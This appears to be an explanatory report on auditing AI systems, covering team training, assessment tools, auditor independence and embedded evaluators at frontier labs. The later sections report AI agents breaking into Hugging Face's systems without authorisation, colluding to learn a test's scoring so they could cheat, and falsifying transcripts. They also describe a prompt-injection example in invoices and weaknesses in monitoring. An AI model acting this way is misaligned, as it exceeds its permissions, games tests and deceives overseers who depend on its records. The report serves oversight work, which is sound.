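| Finding missing stakeholders | Who could this affect without ever contacting us? | Listing only customers and departments |
| Interviewing | How could this fail for you? | Asking people about "bias" or "model accuracy" |
| Setting thresholds | How many people would this failure rate harm in a year? | Choosing a limit after seeing the results |
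| Writing findings | What happened, how often and to whom? | Reporting an average that hides the worst-affected group |
| Calling an outsider | Would anyone have good reason to doubt our answer? | Waiting until the team is stuck |

In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, ORCAA advises starting with the highest-stakes use cases and revising the list of stakeholders throughout a system's life, because some groups only become apparent once people are using it. Setting thresholds may be the hardest skill to teach, since they depend on how much risk the organisation will accept. The UK Government describes deciding how much to accept as the most challenging part of any risk toolkit, and wants a department's board to approve the decision.

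A team should call in an outside reviewer when a failure could cause grave harm, when the team lacks the access or expertise it needs, when its members helped build or choose the system, or when regulators or customers will rely on the assessment.

### A worked exercise

In this invented exercise, an electricity supplier uses an AI assistant to answer customers' messages. The assistant runs on another company's language model. Four members of the supplier's risk team have attended a two-day workshop and are now assessing the assistant with help from the firm that trained them.

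**The firm leads.** The team proposes to assess the whole assistant. The trainer asks them to list what it does, and they name meter readings, bills, house moves and missed payments. They choose to assess how it handles missed payments, because a mistake there could leave someone without power.

The team lists customers, call-centre staff, the supplier and the model's developer as stakeholders. The trainer asks who could be harmed without ever sending a message, and the team adds people who live with the account holder, including those who depend on electrical medical equipment.

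The trainer interviews an adviser from a debt charity while the team takes notes, and a team member then interviews a carer. The adviser explains that people in difficulty rarely write "I can't afford this" and more often ask whether they can pay next month. The carer says she might mention her husband's breathing machine only in passing. The team marks one cell of its Ethical Matrix red for the risk that the assistant treats such a message as an ordinary late payment and the household loses its power.

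**The firm observes.** The assistant is supposed to pass any customer who mentions medical equipment to staff. The team writes 200 test messages and proposes a pass mark of 95%, the supplier's usual target for customer service. The trainer, who has been watching silently, asks how many households the other 5% would be. About 2,000 households with medical equipment contact the assistant about missed payments each year, so it could fail 100 of them and still pass. Before running the test, the team changes the rule so that any failure will lead to an investigation, and staff will take over all conversations about missed payments if more than 0.5% of messages fail.

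The assistant fails on six of the 200 messages, or 3%. At that rate, it would fail about 60 households a year. All six failures are among the 60 messages that mention the equipment indirectly, such as "my husband's on oxygen", so the failure rate for those messages is 10%. If half of real customers write that way, the assistant would fail about 100 households a year. The team needs to read real conversations to find out how many do.

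**The firm reviews the report.** The team writes its report alone, stating in the draft that the assistant "recognises 97% of customers with medical needs". The firm checks the draft with questions like those in GCcollab's *Complete the review checklist*, which Canadian government reviewers use to check whether a team's answers are accurate, whether the documents support them, and whether any discrepancy would change the risk rating. The team then rewrites its finding to say that the assistant failed to pass on six of the 60 customers who mentioned medical equipment indirectly. It recommends that staff handle missed payments until the vendor fixes the problem, and makes the head of customer service responsible.

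The firm finds two other weaknesses. The team planned to repeat its 200 tests after the fix, but an assistant that still failed 1% of the time, twice the limit, would have about a 13% chance of passing all 200. The team would need about 600 tests without a failure to be reasonably confident that the failure rate was below 0.5%.

The team had also accepted the vendor's validation report, although it included no test of how the assistant treats customers with limited English. MacEwan University (2025) lists a missing fairness test as a red flag in its advice on bias audits, and recommends that the auditor watch or carry out the validation. The team can write its own test messages in imperfect English. If it finds a problem it can't explain from the assistant's replies, it will need an outsider with access to the vendor's model.

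By the end, the team has tested a system and written a report, but it has never chosen a use case or found the stakeholders without help. It should therefore assess another use, such as house moves, from the beginning. The firm should also interview a few people itself, because it might not be able to tell from the report that the team missed a stakeholder.

### General courses and credentials

A general course could have taught the supplier's team to calculate failure rates, but it probably wouldn't have taught them how carers mention breathing machines. However, a general course covers more subjects, and employers can compare people who have passed the same exam. BABL AI's students can become certified auditors by completing a project, passing an exam of about 40 questions and signing a code of ethics. They have to renew the certification every year.

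Other credentials suit different jobs. BSI, the British standards body, trains people to plan, conduct, report on and follow up audits against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Lead Auditor Practitioner Qualification* also covers audits of suppliers. This training would help someone check whether the electricity supplier follows its own rules for testing the assistant, but they might need other training to judge whether the tests were any good.

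ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers a credential in AI auditing to people who already hold an auditing qualification. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, certifies people in AI governance more generally. IEEE, the engineers' association, trains assessors to apply its own ethical criteria to AI systems. A client team would probably benefit most if one or two members held a relevant credential and everyone practised on the organisation's own systems.

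### Self-assessment tools

Governments have also published tools that a team can use without a trainer. Canadian federal departments must complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, when they automate decisions about people. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, puts the project on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publish the final results.

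The level also determines how much peer review a project needs. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, Level I projects need none. Projects at Levels II and III need at least one expert reviewer, preferably from outside the department, and Level IV projects need at least two independent reports.

A small change in the answers can remove this requirement. A project with 48 risk points has 28% of the maximum, which puts it at Level II. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but one more takes it past the 80% mark, which lowers its risk score to 40.8, or 24% of the maximum, and moves it to Level I.

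The Government of Canada also tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. A team that knows little about its system could therefore give it a lower risk rating than a team that has studied the same system. Expert reviewers check the answers, but they would never see a project that its team had wrongly rated Level I. Publishing the results gives outsiders some chance to notice the mistake, but giving unknown answers the highest score would be safer.

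The UK toolkit leaves more to the team's judgement. It provides questions on nine kinds of risk, including security, fairness and whether people can challenge a decision. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and multiplies the two scores. It compares the result with the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take, then decides whether to avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it.

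If the electricity supplier used this method, a death with a less than 5% chance of happening would score 5 (1 × 5), the same as an almost certain delay of a few minutes (5 × 1). The supplier should worry more about the death, so a team needs a separate rule for grave harms, like the red cells in ORCAA's matrix. The toolkit's examples of catastrophic impact include losing more than £1 million and delaying a service by more than 24 hours, but not injury or death.

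The toolkit suggests transferring risk by telling users that they rely on the system's output at their own risk. This might reduce the supplier's liability, but it would not prevent failures such as a breathing machine stopping. The toolkit also suggests that people independent of the project team should test the system, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not specify how independent they should be.

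These tools' fixed questions make it easier to compare projects. The tools can also stop a team from forgetting a whole subject, but they can't replace the debt adviser's knowledge of how people ask for help. ORCAA accepts that a team may be able to repeat an audit designed for a specific purpose, but thinks human discussion and judgement will always be essential.

### Do the tools and training work?

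In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 practical tools for responsible AI, such as software, questionnaires and detailed guides. For 63.7% of them, the documentation contained no evidence that anyone had checked whether people could use the tool or it had the intended effect. They warn that such tools may give organisations a false sense of assurance.

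Even the other 36.3% may not work well in practice, because the review counted hypothetical case studies and tests of a tool's code as evidence. For example, it counted model cards based on two hypothetical cases, but later research found that their emphasis on accuracy could lead people to overlook other harms. However, the review looked only at each tool's own documentation, so it would have missed tests that others ran later.

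The tools with some evidence behind them also focus on technical staff. About 78% address developers' work, 11% address end users, and 10% address the communities that a system affects. Only three tools cover both the decision whether to use AI and the monitoring after launch. A client team can therefore find plenty of tested help with data and models, but much less with the kind of interviews that revealed the electricity supplier's most serious risk. This is a good reason for bespoke training to spend more time on interviews than on statistics.

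The case for training rests largely on common sense. BABL AI quotes satisfied graduates and tests what students know, but neither the quotes nor the exams show whether graduates find more risks when they return to work. A training firm could measure this by planting faults in a system and comparing how many of them trained and untrained teams find. It could repeat the test a year later to see how much people had forgotten. A client could check its own team more cheaply by hiring an outsider each year to reassess one or two systems the team had passed.

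### When the trainer becomes the auditor

A firm that has trained a client's team may later offer to audit the team's work. Accountants call this a self-review threat, because auditors have a reason to be lenient about work they helped produce. If the firm in the exercise criticised the electricity supplier's choice of stakeholders, it would also be criticising its own teaching. It might also be lenient because it hopes to sell the supplier more training.

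Even a completely honest firm might share the team's blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula for shared mistakes to study AI systems that audit other AI systems, and the same arithmetic applies to people who have learned the same method. If two reviewers each miss a proportion *p* of the faults, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the proportion that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

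Suppose the client team and the firm each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of faults will get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 12% will.

How serious the conflict is depends on what the firm did. An auditor who once taught a public statistics course to a member of the team has little reason to defend the team's report. The trainer in the exercise steered the team's choice of use case, prompted them to add stakeholders and made them reconsider their threshold, so the firm could not credibly assure a regulator that those decisions were sound. The Government of Canada lists having helped design or implement a system as a possible conflict of interest for its expert reviewers, and warns departments to be careful about reviewing each other's projects. Its examples don't include training the people who assess a system, but the same reasoning applies.

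Hasan and colleagues distinguish between an audit, which an independent reviewer does for the public or another outside party, and an assessment, which serves the client and can include extensive advice. On this view, the firm can review the team's reports as often as the client wants, as long as nobody presents its feedback as an independent audit. If regulators or customers will rely on the result, the client should hire a different firm and disclose who trained its team. The new firm should choose its own stakeholders and tests before it reads the team's report.

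## What keeps a paid reviewer independent and competent?

A firm that audits a team it has trained has an obvious conflict of interest, but most commissioned reviewers have some conflict of interest too. The client usually chooses the reviewer, pays the fee, helps set the scope, controls access and influences what the public learns. Each of these can bias the result even if everyone is honest.

### How an honest review can be biased

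Suppose the vendor of a CV-scoring tool wants an audit and five honest firms offer to do it. The firms make different but reasonable choices about method, such as how to count applicants who gave up halfway. For the same tool, their methods would produce adverse impact ratios of 0.74, 0.77, 0.79, 0.82 and 0.85. If the vendor reads the firms' past reports and hires the most lenient, it gets 0.85, which is above the four-fifths threshold, without anyone falsifying a figure.

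The fee can affect how the auditor interprets the evidence. If a gap could reasonably be rated "moderate" or "serious", an auditor who hopes to be rehired next year may lean towards "moderate". Brundage and colleagues warn that this kind of bias can be unconscious. They say competition for clients reduced some financial auditing to "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis.

A narrow scope can make an accurate report misleading. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. Customers may then mistake the limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system, as some readers of HireVue's press release probably did.

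A company can influence even reviewers who take no money from it, because it controls their access to its systems. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to see its next model, so they may feel pressure to avoid findings that could end the relationship. A non-profit funded by donations can feel this pressure as much as a consultancy.

Finally, a client that can block publication can choose which results people see. Suppose an audit has a 50% chance of missing a certain fault. If a vendor commissions three audits and the auditors' mistakes are unrelated, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will miss it. The vendor can publish only that audit, and readers won't know about the other two.

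### Limits on money and movement

Disclosing financial ties is the easiest safeguard. Brundage and colleagues recommend public registers of auditors' affiliations and investments. A reader who learns that a vendor supplies 40% of its auditor's income will know to be careful, but can't tell whether a reported ratio of 0.82 should have been 0.78. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before the work begins, which is more useful because there is still time to choose a different assessor.

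Another common safeguard is to pay the auditor the same fee whatever the audit finds, as Illinois will require. This removes the most direct incentive to go easy on the client, but Brundage and colleagues consider it insufficient because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable report. If an annual audit costs $500,000, an auditor who upsets the client in the first year of a five-year relationship could lose $2 million in later fees.

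Some other professions limit the share of a firm's income that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that this would be difficult. A specialist auditor whose income came equally from five companies would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for AI, although auditors could also find clients outside frontier AI. They also want a strict separation between auditing and consulting. Without it, a client could reward a friendly auditor with a consulting contract.

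Many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that need auditing, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company under review and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They leave open what to do about indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes the company.

People also move between auditors and developers. An auditor who used to work for the developer may trust old colleagues too easily, and one who hopes to work there has a reason to make a good impression. A cooling-off period, meaning a required wait between the two jobs, would help with both problems, but it would also exclude some of the people who know the systems best. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in safety evaluation had only a few hundred full-time staff working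 on frontier AI.

As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of a developer work on an audit as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor without such ties. The lead auditor could become a figurehead while the subcontractor does the real work. They also suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which research has linked to better results in financial auditing. Signing gives the lead auditor a reason to check the subcontractor's work, but the lead auditor may still lack the expertise to do so.

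### Who else could pay?

None of these limits changes the fact that the client is paying. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money, each with its own advantages and weaknesses:

- **Insurers.** An insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for the consequences, so it wants an accurate audit. But it has less reason to care about harms that its policy excludes or that would cost more than the policy's limit.
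- **Business customers.** A hospital that buys an AI system wants to know whether it works in hospitals. It may not want to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone plan a cyberattack.
- **A fund run by a regulator.** The regulator could choose the auditors as well as pay them, which would stop companies from shopping for lenient ones. The auditors might then worry about pleasing the government.
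- **A levy on the industry.** Every developer would pay into a common fund. If an industry body chose the auditors, however, the companies would still have some influence over them.

Even a 0.1% levy on a developer with $5 billion in annual revenue would raise $5 million a year, enough for ten audits if each cost $500,000.

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these models because there is little evidence on how well they work. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026, before the industry became used to paying its own auditors. A fund whose administrators choose the auditors independently of the developers seems the most promising because it addresses both the fee and the choice of auditor, though the developer would still control access.

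### Control over access and publication

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that evaluate AI. The heads of several frontier AI companies had already called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The letter's signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations. Those organisations could gain work if companies agree to the letter, and they would also have to meet its conditions.

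| Condition | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Evaluators control what they write. No frontier company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them or makes payment depend on findings | The company still chooses them |
| Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and they may publish their disagreements | All of them may share a blind spot |
| Evaluators may publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and speak freely to the board | The company may redact too much |
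| The company may not retaliate, and evaluators have funding that will survive a critical report | The company may decline to renew the arrangement and give another reason |
| Evaluators get the access of senior staff who do similar work | The most important records may not exist |

The right to redact is probably the hardest to design well. Suppose an evaluator discovers a phrase that makes a chatbot give instructions for building a weapon. The company has good reason to remove the phrase from the public report, but it might also cite security to remove a sentence revealing that it knew about the problem for six months. The AI Evaluator Forum would put a time limit on the redaction process and allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, though these categories are still broad enough to cover many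 embarrassing facts.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor confirm whether the published summary is fair, and that an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions. They would also put the company's objections to the findings on record, so readers could see how the auditors responded. These measures would make it much harder to soften a report unnoticed. Stating how many findings the company removed, without describing them, would also help. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept some right to redact when they admitted outside reviewers in autumn 2026.

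A reviewer also needs to be able to withstand a lawsuit. Auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they assess, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems for fear of being sued if a critical report lowers a developer's share price. The researchers suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow professional standards. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would give auditors less reason to be careful, and people harmed by the system might be unable to hold either the auditor or the developer liable.

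### When several reviewers share a blind spot

Reviewers who learned the same method may miss the same faults, and so may the AI tools they increasingly use to read logs and test other AI systems. A tool built on the same model as the system under review may make the same mistakes.

Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey statistics to show how much this matters. If *n* reviewers make mistakes with a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth only as much as this many independent ones:

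*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Research found that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about two independent votes between them. If n reviewers with pairwise correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers, that result implies a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of reviewers would be worth no more than two independent ones.

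For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that auditors stop describing themselves simply as "independent". Each audit would instead get a grade from 0 to 3 on three separate scales:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What do the auditor's AI tools share with the system? | Who could alter the evidence undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators, who review themselves | The same model, safeguards, software and hosting | The system itself |
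| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Some software, safeguards or hosting, but not the same version of the model | Whoever runs the system or keeps its logs |
| 2 | A separate firm that the client pays | At most the same cloud service | Only a provider that invents records before they enter a tamper-evident log |
| 3 | Somebody whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No trained component | Only someone who defeats the secure hardware that produces the records |

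The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. An audit gets a 0 if the auditor runs the client's model on the system's own account of what it did, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. If nobody will disclose which models the two sides use, the second grade can be at most 1.

The paper's main example is an AI agent that checks a company's invoices against its orders and deliveries. A supplier could hide text in an invoice instructing the agent to ignore an overcharge. The company's internal auditors might check the agent's work with a second agent, but if both use the same model, the hidden text is likely to work on both.

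Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how often such a check would work. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause that affects both agents. The second agent would catch only about 9.9% of the faults that the first one missed. If the internal auditors report 60% of what they catch, they would report about 5.9% of the missed faults.

An outside firm that used the same model would do little better. It would reveal only 8.9% of the missed faults, even if it reported 90% of what it caught. An internal team with different AI tools, a rule-based checker and secure records would reveal at least 51.6%. On these assumptions, changing the tools helps far more than hiring an outside firm.

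All these figures follow from assumed values, and nobody has measured how often real auditing agents fail together. With less optimistic assumptions about the different tools, the internal team's figure falls to 30.6%. But whatever the exact numbers, outsiders can inherit the client's blind spots through their software.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that the overall grade can be misleading. They tentatively suggest that audits of high-risk systems score at least 2 on every scale. The internal team with different tools would fail this test because it scores only 1 for who controls it, yet in their model it reveals more of the hardest faults than an audit that just passes. They therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. A high grade also wouldn't show that the auditor asked the right questions or saw all the relevant records, since even a log that can't be altered may omit relevant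 events.

The second scale matters less for a conventional bias audit, in which a person compares pass rates without using AI, but the third still applies. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that New York City's definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's relationships with the companies involved. An auditor with no financial ties to an employer could meet that definition even if the employer or vendor had altered the data used in the audit.

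### Accreditation and what a certificate covers

An independent reviewer may still not know how to do the work. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found no system for approving auditors in most sectors and suggested that accreditation might help. Accreditation means that an authorised body formally recognises an assessor as competent and impartial.

One such system already exists for AI management. It has three levels:

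1. An organisation sets up an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which it manages its use of AI. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 lists the requirements.
2. A certification body audits the organisation against that standard and, if it passes, issues a certificate.
3. An accreditation body checks the certification body. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems.

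ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to be impartial, which should help prevent the more obvious conflicts of interest. However, Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the standard doesn't address whether the certifier's AI tools share a model with the client's systems or whether someone could have altered the evidence. An accredited certifier could therefore score well on the first of their three scales but badly on the other two.

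An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, so it doesn't show that a particular system is safe. Suppose the CV vendor's policy is to test every new version of its tool for bias and have a manager sign the results. The certifier checks ten versions, finds a signed test report for each and concludes that staff follow the policy. But the test compares only men and women, and the tool rejects applicants over 50 at twice the rate of younger ones. A careful certifier might notice that the test ignores age, but would not normally run the tool to see how it treats older applicants.

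The certificate is still useful because a vendor that tests every version and keeps the results is more likely to notice a problem, and an outside reviewer can learn a lot from those records. A buyer should treat the certificate as a reason to ask for them, but should also find out who has tested the tool for the job the buyer needs it to do.

Assessing the systems themselves takes a wider range of skills. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and controls. She argues that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. A new service from the American accountants' association AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company tries to combine the two by pairing an established examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its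 AI agents.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI. Accredited auditors would need a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let auditors draw on university researchers while they trained. If an audit needed several specialities, several firms could work under one lead auditor, who would be responsible for the whole report.

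A qualification can show what auditors know, but not whether they work carefully when a client would prefer that they didn't. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would inspect auditors and could fine them or revoke their accreditation. It might also give a second auditor the same access as the first and check whether they reached the same conclusions.

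Repeating a sample of audits seems the best of these checks, because it could reveal both incompetence and leniency. If the second auditor keeps finding serious faults that the first one missed, the oversight body should investigate the first auditor, whatever its qualifications. But repeating audits is expensive, and it works only if the second auditor doesn't use the same flawed methods. The AI companies or the auditors could also gain influence over the oversight body. Brundage and colleagues propose giving people from outside both industries a significant share of the seats on its board and funding it from several sources.

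### The White House accord

Neither the accreditation programme nor the oversight body exists yet for frontier AI, but the leading companies have already promised to use outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

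1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
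4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer helps protect reviewers by giving them a way to reach directors without going through the managers whose work they have criticised. However, the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

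Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out the external assessment, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A company could claim to have kept its promise after a two-week document review by a consultancy that had helped design its controls, or after giving several specialist organisations six months of access and letting them publish what they found.

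Desai has a commercial interest in this argument because she is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. Another auditor made a similar case three days later in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), whose summary openly mentions the benefit to auditors who do the work properly and don't want others to undercut them.

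The objection is still good, but Desai's interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy. She suggests minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent checks on quality, with accreditation "where appropriate". If regulators or companies accepted only firms with existing accreditations, they might exclude small research organisations that are better at testing whether a model can deceive people or help with a cyberattack. Matching the qualifications to the question under review, and applying the same conflict-of-interest rules to everyone, would make more sense.

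For now, the companies may write these rules themselves. Under the accord, they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and Mascellino reports that the accord's measures could later become law. If the companies define an independent auditor at those meetings, they will have a reason to choose a definition that is easy to satisfy. Adopting the AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions would be a better start, although lawmakers would still need to decide who chooses the auditors and who pays them.

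## What have outside reviewers done inside frontier AI companies?

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models remotely, shortly before release. In 2026 several of them began working inside the companies, where they have investigated a break-in, tested monitoring systems and checked a company's claims about its own risks. Most of the published work comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator.

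### What testing from outside misses

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and releases it in September. In the meantime, its engineers use thousands of copies as agents to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. An outsider who tests the model in August learns almost nothing about how the company used it over the previous five months.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst harms could happen in that period. For example, a model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. The risk also depends on the company's practices, such as how staff respond to alerts and whether monitoring covers every place where they use the model. Tests of the finished model reveal little about either, and the model may behave better if it recognises that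 it is being tested.

Apollo wants to do this kind of work inside companies, so it has an interest in the argument, but recent events support its case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so no outside tester would have received it.

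A company's own searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test, and found three cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without authorisation. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth case itself, but might not have done so if it had not been collecting transcripts for METR.

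### The Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate the break-in: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August.

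The two sides had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or planning to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it, and did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test that OpenAI was running contribute to their behaviour?

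OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The agreement excluded everything else, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether that behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were good enough. The investigators could therefore report very little about OpenAI beyond how its agents behaved.

The day before the agreement, METR published its views on what a thorough investigation of such an incident would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises them, so readers can compare them with what the team got.

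| What METR said investigators need | What the team had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied about 5% of the agents, but not of the main research model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was outside the scope |

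The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to ask for data. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by looking for signs of the break-in. A search like that would probably miss agents that had the chance to join but didn't. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave it 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board on which the attack was organised. To check that these were nearly complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Other reviewers could use the same check whenever a client chooses which records they see.

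The investigators answered most of their questions in some detail. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They joined mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. The test contributed to this because, by its creators' estimate, 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way.

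The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they noticed were small and obvious experiments, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

Their biggest difficulty was the volume of evidence. Many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the team sometimes took a while to catch. In one case, it described an act without making clear that the act was malicious or deceptive. Copies of the same model had joined the attack, and the team could not rule out that it had lied to them. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for what an auditor's AI tools share with the system under review, this arrangement would score at or near zero. The team could not have covered so much material in six days without AI,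 but having another developer's model analyse a sample would have been a useful check.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public report, so the team paraphrased others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues write that, apart from the redactions they mention, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also acknowledge that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission is good evidence that the pressure Brundage and colleagues describe can affect experienced reviewers who take no fee.

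A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The comparison is fair about scope, because a crash investigator who could study the pilot's actions but not the airline's safety checks could not recommend much.

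OpenAI later let outsiders examine one of the excluded subjects. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

### The terms that followed

The embedded access that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 was meant to be "employee-like". Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Later that month, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from a non-profit that studies AI governance, set out seven questions that such an arrangement has to settle:

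1. Which systems and practices can the evaluators examine?
2. How can they gather information?
3. How long does the assessment last?
4. When does it take place?
5. What terms govern it?
6. How do the findings become public?
7. Whom can the evaluators turn to if they find something alarming or run into a dispute?

GovAI recommends that assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. It says they should cover at least three subjects: how the company monitors its internal agents, what it allows those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developer intended.

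Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to review inside the company than OpenAI's agreements are. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it wanted to close the gap between what it and evaluators know about its systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees also received company equipment and workspace.

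A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each on a different subject. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of these agreements, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* by Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

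| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people; Anthropic promised ongoing access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | The risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
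| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
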